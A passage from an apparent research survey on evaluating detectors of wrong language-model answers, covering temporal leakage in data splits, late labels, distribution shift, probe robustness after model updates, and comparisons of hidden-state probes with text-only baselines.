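To avoid using the same data twice, a researcher can use separate data for each step. After correcting their detector of conflicts between old and new facts, Hossain and colleagues fitted the probe, the calibration and the thresholds on three different sets and reported results on a fourth. They divided the data by subject, not by date. In a past-only version, the four sets would be successive periods. It can also be hard to get enough positive cases in each set. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the threshold set had 58 positive cases and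 the calibration set only 32.

### Labels that arrive late

Labels can leak later information even when every answer is on the correct side of the cut. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer in March, the researcher's test period starts in June, and a customer discovers the mistake in August. A monitor built in June would have had no label for that answer, or the wrong one.

When people report only errors, wrong answers that haven't been reported yet are often mistaken for right ones. If a model gives 100 wrong answers in May and users report 30 of them by the end of the month, a classifier that treats the other 70 as right learns from 70 false labels, most of them about the newest topics. To avoid this, the researcher can wait until nearly all reports have come in or leave recent answers out of the training data. Late labels are fine for the test answers, because the researcher uses them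 only to grade the detectors.

*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts about public policy, had only three confirmed failures among the recent measures that the forecasting model couldn't have read about in training. Failures take longer to confirm than passages because a stalled bill counts as failed only when the legislature's session ends, which can take up to two years. *GPS-Bench* leaves this comparison out of its main results and keeps 68 dated predictions to check after January 2027.

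A wrong-answer detector has the same problem if errors take longer to confirm than correct answers. Recent training data then contain too few errors, and dropping all unlabelled answers doesn't fix this, because it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. Applying the same waiting period to all answers is safer.

### Encoders and judges trained on later text

A researcher can fit a classifier only on earlier data and still bring in later information through a pretrained model. In the library example, an encoder trained the following year would have had many texts mentioning the library in its training data, and might represent the library's name much like the names of other programming tools. A large language model judge that had learned the library's documentation could answer the question itself and spot the error. Neither model would have been available on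 1 December.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that, in three text collections, language models fit text best when it comes from years close to their training data. The effect on a classifier's score is harder to measure. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to measure it for fact-checking, which is related to wrong-answer detection but deals with claims made by people. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B whether 2,554 claims were true, without giving it evidence, and then repeated the test with the names of people, places and organisations masked.

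Masking lowered Qwen's accuracy only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Accuracy fell so little because most of the claims were false, and a model that rejected every claim would have scored 67.9%. Some of the fall in recognised true claims must come from the masking itself, since nobody can judge whether an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. But a control model whose training ended before the events changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that Qwen had partly relied on knowing how the events turned out.

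Retrieved documents can leak in the same way. With web pages from after the claim, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of the gain, 3.1 points, strictly to hindsight. The rest could be because the earlier evidence was sparse, and more than half of the claims had none with a usable date. On a second dataset, where few pages were from after the claims, the gain was negligible. A judge that can search the web therefore needs a date limit too.

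One remedy is to use models trained only on text from before a given date, such as those in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). The researchers say some later text may slip in because recorded publication dates can be wrong. To check for this, they give a model three successive US presidents with the years they took office and ask it for the next. GPT-2 XL, an older model, correctly named all four presidents from before its cutoff but neither of the two later ones, answering "James Mattis" for 2024. A model that names later presidents correctly must have seen later text, but one that fails may still have seen some.

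Another remedy is to use test data that are newer than every pretrained model in the comparison. *AssayBench* includes a second test set for this purpose, because language models had probably been trained on many of the publications behind the main one. The second set has only 19 experiments, all published after September 2025, so it can detect only large differences.

Knowledge of later events doesn't always raise the score. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tests systems that propose research questions based on the astronomy literature up to a certain year. For one system, which used GPT-4.1, later papers answered 14.7% of the questions when those papers predated the end of the model's training, and 16.0% when they came after it. The questions were broad and about topics that were already active, so knowledge of the future was of little use. With only 50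 questions per cutoff year, the test could have missed a moderate effect. A strong judge of wrong answers is more likely to benefit from such knowledge, because its task depends on having the right answer.

### Measured differences in other prediction tasks

Four studies from other fields show how much the split can matter and how easily a split by date can fail to work as intended. None involves wrong answers by language models.

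Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, predicted how soon programmers would remove lines of code from 120 software projects. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. Within projects, concordance was 0.71 when lines from different files went into training and test data, but 0.61 when the model trained on earlier lines and predicted later ones. Over all projects together, there are also results for splits in between:

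| Separation of training and test lines | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By file, with lines removed in one event kept together | 0.77 |
| By the commit (set of changes) that added the line | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

No feature contained information from after the programmer wrote the line. Gurov traces most of the leak to lines that entered a project in the same commit and tended to have the same outcome. Keeping each commit's lines on the same side of the split removes about 0.08 of the 0.11 difference. A split by date also keeps them together, because all lines in a commit have the same date. Only the remaining 0.03 or so can be due to time itself, so a researcher who compares a random split with a past-only one should include a grouped split to see which problem caused the drop.

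The results also varied between periods. Gurov trained the model at five cutoffs, each followed by a six-month test, and concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. A test at only one cutoff could have made the method look nearly useless or fairly good.

A split by date doesn't always separate related items. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) examined records of hard drives, mortgages, ships and hospital patients. When the latest 20% of the time range was used for testing, 95% of the drives and 75% of the mortgages had records in both the training and test periods. Hendel then compared two models on the same test records, one trained on earlier records of the same drives or mortgages and the other trained only on records of different drives or mortgages. The first model's AUROC was higher by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. Leaving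 a gap between the training and test periods reduced these differences to 0.019 and 0.032, and the difference for drives was no longer clearly above zero.

This overlap is acceptable if a company will keep serving the same customers, because the detector can then learn from their earlier questions. To find out how the detector will do with new customers, the company has to separate the data by customer as well as by date.

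Hendel also shows that having the same patients in the training and test data can stop improving scores when the model trains only on outcomes already known at the time of prediction. In one test, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would develop sepsis within 12 hours. When each patient's hours were split at random, training on other hours from the same patient raised the AUROC by up to 0.151. When the training data contained only earlier hours whose outcome was already known, the advantage disappeared (−0.007). The two results aren't fully comparable, because all the earlier hours that qualified were negative cases, which gave the model much less to learn from.

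Clinical data also show how keeping each patient's records together can undo a split by date. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, predicted which entries in a daily hospital questionnaire would change by the next day. They first assigned each patient to the training or test data by the date of the patient's first record. No patient was in both sets, but if someone first came in 2016 and returned in 2021, their 2021 records also went into the training data. The training and test periods therefore overlapped by thirteen months.

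To fix this, Fracarolli and Riezler required all of a patient's records to fall on the same side of each cut. They dropped the 38 of 2,694 patients for whom this was impossible and refitted all the preprocessing on the training period. A simple predictor then had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.831 under a random split by patient. They don't attribute the difference to elapsed time alone, because the later test period fell entirely within the COVID-19 pandemic and its patients were much sicker. A researcher studying wrong answers could make the same mistake by keeping all answers to a question together but dating the group by the first time anyone asked it.

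The fourth case is the closest in method because it uses TF-IDF with logistic regression. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) predicts the outcomes of court cases from three periods: 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026. A classifier trained on the first period was 86.5% accurate on other cases from that period and 58.6% accurate on cases from the last, after Russia's full-scale invasion had changed the law and the mix of cases.

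Most of this 27.9-point fall occurred because the later cases were harder to predict. Even a classifier trained on cases from the last period reached only 69.3% there. Compared with that classifier on the same test cases, which is a fairer comparison, the one trained on the first period scored 10.7 points lower and the one trained on the middle period 4.8 points lower. A researcher who drew training and test cases at random from the last period would report 69.3%, which no classifier built before 2022 could have been expected to reach.

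Even these tests don't follow the rule completely. All the classifiers used one TF-IDF vocabulary of 162,152 features, which Ovcharov built from the training texts of all three periods. The idf values in the first period's classifier therefore depended partly on wartime judgments. Ovcharov doesn't measure the effect, which may be small for the reasons given above. He also reports 5,000 training cases per period, but the released dataset has only 2,610 cases from the first.

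### The missing test for wrong answers

No published study appears to have compared fitting a text-only detector of wrong answers on randomly chosen data with fitting it only on earlier data. The closest work controls for other kinds of leakage. Li and colleagues refitted the vocabulary, idf, scaling and penalty within each training set, for both the text baseline and the hidden states, but they grouped their data by prompt and ignored dates. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* draws its questions from a pool in an arbitrary order. Kazei used questions about events from before and after the model's training cutoff but split them at random, so the text baseline could learn from the later questions how often the model fails on recent events.

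The results from other fields don't provide a number to use instead. The advantage of a random split ranged from nothing for clicks on one start date to about 0.10 for lines of code within projects, and part of that 0.10 came from related items rather than time. A random-split AUROC for a text-only baseline may therefore be about right or much too high.

To run this simple experiment, a researcher could set aside half the questions from the last month of a dated collection as the test set. The researcher would train one version of the baseline only on earlier months. For the other version, they would replace some of those earlier answers with answers to the remaining questions from the last month, keeping the numbers of right and wrong answers the same in both training sets. Doing the same for a probe would fill in the four cells of the library table with measured values.

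## What changes between earlier and later data

A text-only baseline fitted only on earlier data will often do worse on later data, even without leakage. Refitting on newer labels recovers some of the loss, but not necessarily all. In Ovcharov's study of court cases, most of the loss occurred because later cases were harder to predict, and refitting did not recover that part.

The questions, the error rate, the style of the answers, and the chance that a given text is wrong can all change between the earlier and later data. These changes often occur together, but each harms a detector's performance in a different way.

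### Four kinds of change

A change in the mix of questions can lower a classifier's AUROC. The earlier classifier, which distinguishes only hard questions (90% of answers wrong) from easy ones (10% wrong), gives the two groups scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Its AUROC was 0.90 when the groups were equally large. If users then ask fewer hard questions, so that these account for only 100 of 1,000 answers, the wrong answers include 90 from each group, while the right answers include 10 from the hard group and 810 from the easy one. The classifier gives the higher score to 50% of the wrong answers and 1.2% of the right ones, so its AUROC falls to ½ × (1 + 0.50 − 0.012) = 0.74.

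This classifier's probabilities are still exactly right, and refitting would produce the same classifier. The new mix of questions is harder to rank. But when users start asking about something new, like the software library in the last section, the classifier lacks a weight it needs, and refitting helps once labels are available.

If the error rate changes but right and wrong answers each look the same as before, the AUROC, recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. But precision changes, as it did in the first section when a better model made fewer errors.

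*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows how far precision can fall when failures are rarer, in the related problem of detecting runs in which an AI agent failed at its task. The detector caught 63% of failed runs with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision was 0.98 in the test collection, where 87% of runs had failed. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

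The predicted probabilities also become wrong, but for logistic regression the repair is a single addition to the constant:

ln(π_new ÷ (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old ÷ (1 − π_old)).

Here π is the share of answers that are wrong. If it falls from 10% to 2%, the amount added to each answer's z is −1.69. The hedged answer about Turner goes from a z of −0.32 and a probability of 0.42 to a z of −2.01 and a probability of 0.12. Every other answer's z falls by the same amount, so the order stays the same. In practice, a better model probably doesn't lose its errors at random. If it stops making the mistakes that were easiest to spot from the text, the remaining ones are harder to find and the AUROC falls too.

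Changes in style can do little harm to a baseline's ranking of answers or damage it badly. If a new model version simply writes longer answers, as in the earlier threshold example, a length-based baseline's scores all rise by about the same amount and the order hardly changes. Moving the threshold then fixes the false alarms, and this requires no new labels if the aim is to send a fixed share of answers to a reviewer.

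The problem is worse if the new version stops hedging. Without the word "probably", the answer about Turner scores 0.06, whether or not it is right. Refitting then helps only if some other cue in the text still separates wrong answers from right ones.

Finally, the same text can become more or less likely to be wrong. An answer that names a country's prime minister may be right until an election and wrong afterwards. A company may also train its model to hedge on disputed topics, where hedged answers are right. The baseline still scores answers containing "probably" as more likely to be wrong, so its AUROC can fall below 0.5. Refitting fixes this as long as the old examples don't outweigh the new ones.

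| What changes | Ranking (AUROC) | Thresholds and probabilities | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of familiar questions | Can fall | Probabilities can stay right while recall and false alarms change | None, if the probabilities were right |
| New subjects | Often falls | Both can be wrong | Refit once labels arrive |
| Error rate alone | Stays the same | Precision and probabilities change | Adjust the constant |
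| Style, equally for right and wrong answers | Hardly changes | False-alarm rate changes | Move the threshold |
| Style, with the loss of a cue | Falls | Both can be wrong | Refit, if another cue exists |
| Chance that the same text is wrong | Falls, possibly below 0.5 | Both can be wrong | Refit with less weight on old data |

### Changes over calendar time

There is good evidence that both text and error rates change from year to year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* examines three large collections of web pages from 2013 to 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. Some of this change comes from how the pages were collected. Subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more sites.

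To see whether this affects a language model, the researchers trained a small model on each year's text and tested it on every year. From each loss, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. Like Ovcharov's comparison of old and new classifiers, this removes the effect of some years being harder than others. As the gap between training and test years widened, the remaining loss grew faster for models tested on text later than their training data than for models tested on earlier text. A monitor in use always works in the harder direction, from earlier text to later.

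A fixed model's accuracy also changes with the date of the material, but not always in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on newer papers in a test of scientific citations, but better on newer articles in a test of news questions. Someone who assumed that errors are always more common on newer material would have adjusted a baseline in the wrong direction for the news questions.

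Recent results are the best predictor of a model's accuracy. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the previous year's accuracy differed from the next year's by 2.0 percentage points on average, while the average over all earlier years differed from it by 3.1. The changes were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that its maintainers keep adding to. A model's accuracy there differed from its score a month earlier by 8.2 points on average, and from its score a year earlier by 18.7.

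These results are about language models, so they show that the error rate changes but not whether a text-only baseline still ranks answers well. But a baseline's constant depends on an assumed error rate. If that rate came from last year's labels, the baseline's probabilities would be badly wrong on data like LiveCodeBench's, even if it still ranked answers just as well.

The closest evidence on the ranking itself comes from other kinds of text classification. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, trained classifiers on one year of data and tested them on every other year, using two collections of social media posts and one of book reviews. They kept the proportions of the labels the same in every year, so a change in those proportions can't explain the results. Performance dropped as the gap between training and test years grew, but it dropped less for book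 reviews, where the language is more stable. By analogy, a baseline for school mathematics might last longer than one for questions about the news.

Alkhalifa and colleagues also found that the classifier that did best on data from its own year usually stayed the best later on. This doesn't hold everywhere. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, choosing the model with the best average over all past years meant choosing Llama-3.1-70B for sorting papers by subject in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3-32B was actually best in 10 of them. It is therefore safer to repeat the comparison on recent data before choosing a baseline.

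### How much old data to keep

Recent labels are usually more useful than old ones for refitting a baseline. In one experiment from *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labelled examples drawn either from all previous years or from the latest year alone. The recent examples gave higher average accuracy the following year at every training-set size and in every test year, by 2.63 points overall.

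The number of examples was the same in both cases, so this doesn't mean that old data should be thrown away. A team with five years of evenly spread labels would give up four-fifths of them by using only the latest year, and a classifier with thousands of word features may overfit on what remains. When the same researchers compared training language models on all past text with training on the last five years, the shorter window usually helped on web pages and medical papers but showed no clear advantage on scientific preprints.

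A compromise is to keep old examples but give them less weight, for instance 0.5 raised to the power of (age ÷ half-life). With a half-life of three months, an answer from a year ago counts one-sixteenth as much as a new one. The half-life is another setting to choose on recent validation data from before the test period. In the experiment on training windows, choosing a window based on the latest year's results gave the better window for the next year in 97% of cases. On web pages, choosing based on five-year-old results did so only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

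The newest labels are also the least complete, since some errors have yet to be found. Naagarajan and Streif tested how much counting failures as successes matters for their agent detectors, which learn what successful runs look like and flag runs that differ. One detector measures how far a run's text is from the average text of successful runs, and the other does the same with hidden states. When failed runs made up 30% of the runs labeled successful, the text detector's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the hidden-state detector's changed little, from 0.842 to 0.849. They started with only 21 successful runs, and a text classifier trained on both right and wrong answers might react differently. But refitting on new data before its errors are found can make a text-based detector worse.

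### New versions of the model

Unlike a text-only baseline, a probe takes as input a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model's weights. If a company updates the model, the numbers can change even for the same text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were designed to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. None were designed to detect wrong answers.

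Duan trained the probes on the original models, then updated the models in two main ways without changing the probes. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with a method called LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the original ones. The added weights can stay separate or be merged into the model, and QLoRA combines LoRA with quantization.

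| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The percentages come from 2,520 tests, but these cover only two models and four targets, and many repeat the same probe at another layer or with another sample of training data, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large and appeared in both models. Results also varied by target, with 57% of the tests for personal information showing a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for requests to refuse.

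Fine-tuning mostly moved the information without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the tests, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair took less work because it needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. By a lenient standard, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A probe passed if it regained half of its loss or rose above 0.70. The repaired probes for personal information did better, returning to about their original level.

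Duan's main tests used a fixed set of prompts with fixed labels, and the updates changed neither. A text-only baseline would therefore have given each prompt the same score before and after the updates, with no loss in performance. Duan did not test one, but points out that text-based safety filters are easier to reuse across models for this reason.

Wrong answers are a harder target because an update changes the answers themselves. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on history, a subject the model used to get wrong often. A text-only baseline can still process the new answers, but it has learned to flag answers about history and will now flag many correct ones. A probe may have learned the same pattern, and the hidden states it reads have also changed. Realignment can correct for the change in hidden states, but both detectors need new labels to learn which questions the updated model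 gets wrong.

Some probes still work on later versions of a model. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted to track a model's progress during training without running long tests each time. They used checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. At one checkpoint, they had the model answer each question several times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the question and the model's internal states. They then used the probe on later checkpoints, where it worked reasonably well. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.75 and cut the time for an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes.

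This doesn't contradict Duan's results. Liu and colleagues' probes are small neural networks or weights added inside the model, and are much more flexible than a linear probe. They also predict whether the model can solve a question, and a question that is hard at one checkpoint is often still hard at the next. A text classifier that sees only the question could also use this pattern, so the transfer alone doesn't show that the hidden states were needed.

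### Answers that go out of date

An answer can also become wrong because the world changes while the model stays the same. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, mentioned in an earlier section under its other title, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,342 facts about who governs a place, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, with the dates when each person or owner took over. A fact counts as outdated for a model if whoever held the role or owned the company at the end of the model's training no longer does in April 2026.

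Outdated facts are a narrower target than wrong answers. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered Toshiba, although Sharp had already taken over. That answer is wrong, but a probe for outdated facts should not flag it, because the ownership had not changed since the model's training.

Elbadry and colleagues kept only questions about years after the end of each model's training, so that the year in the question could not serve as a shortcut. For one Gemma model, this moved the best layer from the 10th to the 33rd.

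They report that detectors of uncertainty or incorrectness scored only 0.49 to 0.57 at finding outdated facts, and conclude that such methods cannot, by construction, detect them. That seems too strong, since they also report that a score for correctness separated outdated from current facts with an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral-7B. None of those methods was a text classifier trained on the same labels. Such a classifier could learn, for example, that football clubs change coaches more often than companies change owners.

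One test gives identical questions to two models whose training ended at different times. Suppose a club changed its coach in 2023. A model trained up to 2022 would have outdated information about the coach, but a model trained up to 2024 would not. Across twelve pairs of models, the probe on the older model gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998. A single text-only baseline reads only the question, so it always gives both models the same score, which counts as a tie and yields 0.5.

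The test's one weakness is that each model needs its own probe, and the two probes were trained on different labels because more facts are outdated for the older model. Two text classifiers trained separately on those labels could also score the same question differently, for instance by learning different years after which facts tend to be outdated. Running the same test with two such classifiers would show how much of the result comes from the models' hidden states and how much from the labels.

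The last kind of change in the table for a text-only baseline in use is outdated answers. An answer that names the former coach was correct last year and is wrong now, even though its text is the same. With refitting, the classifier can learn that this name now suggests an incorrect answer, but only after someone has labelled answers that contain it.

### Long conversations

The relation between text and error can also change within a single conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) examined how a model's own earlier replies affect its performance as they accumulate. In the first of two experiments, the user revealed a maths problem piece by piece over four to nine turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of 48 problems when its earlier replies were included, compared with 90% when it was given only the user's messages. Including earlier replies reduced Mistral-7B's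 accuracy from 35% to 6%, while a smaller drop for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically clear.

The second experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which the model had to track information such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact answer, and the questions did not get harder. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When the model got a correct summary of the current state at each turn, its accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher, so the questions were not the problem.

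Şenol tested whether measures of reasoning quality could give early warning of this collapse. Three of them need no reference answer: how often repeated answers agree, how similar the wording of repeated replies is, and whether consecutive steps in a reply contradict each other. Agreement between answers and consistency between steps fell far less than accuracy, and the similarity of wording rose. None of the measures gave a reliable early warning across models, although the two that need repeated replies were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. Detecting a decline within one conversation is also statistically difficult, and the alarms Şenol tested could detect only very large drops.

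A likely reason is that the model carries a mistake forward. If it miscounts the crates in a warehouse on turn 7, its later answers can follow from the wrong total and still be fluent and consistent with earlier replies. A text-only baseline fitted on the first few turns, where about 40% of answers are wrong, may therefore give similar scores on turn 20, where 90% are wrong.

None of Şenol's measures is a classifier trained on wrong answers, and a text-only baseline could do better in two ways. It could use the turn number, which would raise its AUROC over the whole conversation but wouldn't help it separate right and wrong answers at the same turn. Or it could recompute the total from the full transcript, which a capable language model might manage, though TF-IDF can't keep a running count of crates. The user's messages contain everything needed to do this, unlike with errors caused by a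 hidden fault in the model's internal state.

In the first experiment, Mistral-7B often failed because it was still asking for more information on the last turn, when it already had all of it. A text-only baseline can learn to recognise this from the reply.

### A different source of text

Text can change for reasons that have nothing to do with time. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that help customers of an airline and a shop, with a second language model playing the customer. In one collection the customer was GPT-4o, and in others it was the open model Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the AUROC of their two detectors for failed runs:

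| Who plays the customer | Runs (successful) | Text | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 (21) | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 150 (13) | 0.547 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, more varied replies from the agent | 660 (64) | 0.551 | 0.787 |

Replacing the customer reduced the text detector's performance to near chance but barely changed the internal detector's. The text detector processes only the agent's messages, so the new customer must have affected it through the agent's replies. Refitting the detector did not help. The researchers had built its picture of a successful run from the same collection they tested it on, so it was not out of date.

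However, the drop is small on airline tasks alone, where the text detector scored 0.77 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.75 with Qwen, though the researchers calculated the two figures slightly differently. Most of the drop therefore comes from the shop tasks, where the GPT-4o collection has only five successful runs, or from combining the two kinds of task. In the collection of 660 runs, the text detector scored 0.69 on airline tasks and 0.61 on shop tasks, but only 0.55 on both combined. Its scores are evidently not comparable between the two kinds of task, and a separate reference for each would recover part of the loss. The text detector is also a simple distance, and a trained classifier might hold up better.

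This was a change of source, not of date, but the two are easy to confuse in a dated collection. If a company switched to a different simulated customer in July, the text detector's AUROC would fall sharply from June to July, and a researcher who had not recorded the switch would attribute the fall to the passage of time.

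## Whether hidden states add to what the text shows

Probes on hidden states usually predict wrong answers better than classifiers that count words. The lead shrinks when the text classifier is stronger, and on some data it disappears. Researchers disagree about what explains the lead. Some attribute it to privileged knowledge, meaning information in a model's hidden states about its own correctness that an outside observer can't recover. Others find that a second language model predicts the first model's mistakes roughly as well as the first model does.

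### Gains over length and TF-IDF

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe with two text classifiers on mathematics and programming problems. The probe used hidden states recorded after the model had processed the question and before it wrote anything. One text classifier used only the number of words in the question, and the other used TF-IDF. They used validation data to choose the probe's layer and token and every classifier's penalty, then scored the test questions once. For mathematics, the target was whether the most common of five answers was right.

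On MATH, a set of competition problems with 5,000 test questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.838 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.845 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. TF-IDF reached 0.771 and 0.761, and length reached about 0.70. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three reasoning settings, the probe led TF-IDF by 0.06 to 0.08. The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but GPT-OSS-20B got about 400 questions wrong even at its highest setting, so a lead of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the lead ranged from 0.05 to 0.22. The smallest lead is uncertain because it comes from a model that made only about 74 mistakes.

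Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the probe gets worse as the model reasons more, with its average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 falling from 0.78 at GPT-OSS-20B's lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at its highest. A low score on AIME 2025, a competition set of only 30 questions, pulled down the second average. The model got two of the 30 wrong at the highest setting, which leaves 2 × 28 = 56 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.375. Its AUROC barely changed on MATH, from 0.848 to 0.855, and fell on GSM8K from 0.767 to 0.680. More reasoning may therefore hurt the probe on some problems, but by much less than the average suggests.

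Word counts (TF-IDF) were more competitive with the probe on code. On 341 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 depending on the model, and TF-IDF's was as high as 0.86. The wording of a programming problem is evidently a good predictor of whether these models can solve it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each MATH question to one of five models or settings, weighing the chance of success against the cost. This gave 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 when the most expensive setting answered everything. A router based on embeddings of the questions cost $38.60 because it sent 94% of the questions to the most expensive setting. The researchers did not test a router based on TF-IDF scores, so it isn't clear how much of the saving depended on hidden states.

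Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a larger gap. They had Qwen2.5-3B solve MATH problems in numbered steps. A probe on the hidden state after the first step predicted with an AUROC of 0.787 whether the final answer would be wrong, while TF-IDF on the text of that step reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues call this 0.197 difference a "concealment gap" and conclude that the model detects its own errors without expressing them.

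The size of this gap is uncertain. The 95% interval for the probe's score runs from 0.634 to 0.840, and no interval is given for the gap itself. One table gives the 0.787 figure for 89 problems, and another gives it for 200. The text classifier also received only the first step as input, while the hidden state depends on the problem as well.

An example from the study shows how much the choice of text classifier matters. The model was asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each. It correctly found 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. This mistake is visible in the text, so a classifier that can relate "week" to "30" could catch it, although TF-IDF can't. The probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932, and Yuan and colleagues say that no surface cue distinguishes it from a correct one.

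### Comparisons with neural text classifiers

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of small neural network on either a language model's hidden states or BERT's representation of the text. The language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, solved three kinds of mathematics problems step by step: multiple-choice algebra, olympiad problems and Chinese school exercises. For each of the six combinations of model and problem type, the researchers collected 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers. Half of the answers were correct, so a constant guess has an accuracy of 50%.

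Before the model had written anything, the probe was more accurate in all six cases. For Llama, it led by 6.5 percentage points on algebra, 7.3 on olympiad problems and 2.9 on school exercises. For Mistral, the leads were 4.6, 3.0 and 1.6 points. With 1,000 test answers, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so any one of the smallest leads could be noise, but noise alone would rarely put the probe ahead in all six cases.

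Afzal and colleagues also tested BERT and the probe on partial solutions, cutting each solution at every tenth of its length. On Mistral's algebra solutions, BERT was more accurate at five of the nine cuts, but the probe was more accurate on the complete solutions, at 80.2% against 71.8%. On Llama's complete algebra solutions, the probe was 69.4% accurate and BERT 50.6%.

Afzal and colleagues take BERT's lower scores as evidence that the hidden states contain information that the text's linguistic features don't. But a classifier that does no better than chance when given a complete solution is a poor measure of what the text contains. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens. An olympiad problem and Llama's solution together averaged about 470 tokens, so BERT probably never received the end of many solutions.

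*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives several text classifiers the same 48 tokens of reasoning, which makes it easier to measure how the choice of classifier affects the comparison with hidden states. The first test covered 412 answers to 165 logic questions, 45 of them wrong. The hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and TF-IDF had 0.641, a lead of 0.118 for the probe (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206). A fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 0.770, slightly above the probe. Whether the probe showed a gain over the text therefore depended on which text classifier it was compared with.

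DeBERTa's result, however, depended on how the answers were labeled. The model that wrote the answers sometimes gave a final answer, kept writing, and then gave another. Labeling by the first answer instead of the last changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. Both figures are uncertain because only 29 test answers counted as wrong under the new labels, but the probe was more stable. Using a larger text classifier didn't help. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.552 with the original labels.

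The second test used 1,164 harder questions and a baseline that combined token probabilities with six features of the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (−0.006 to 0.109). When both methods also used the question features, hidden states scored only 0.014 higher than TF-IDF (−0.023 to 0.050). One of the six features was which option is correct, which nobody would know in practice, so the baseline was stricter than a real monitor's could be.

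The other results were similarly uncertain. On GSM8K, hidden states added 0.059 (interval −0.039 to 0.156) to token probabilities and features of the problem. On the logic questions, they added 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) for an earlier version of the same model.

Once the model had finished four attempts at each question, the early probe also added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the answers' length, their token probabilities and how well they agreed. The baseline's score for choosing which answers to trust changed by less than 0.001 when the probe was added. The probe's remaining advantage was that it needed only 48 tokens of one attempt.

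### Predictions by other language models

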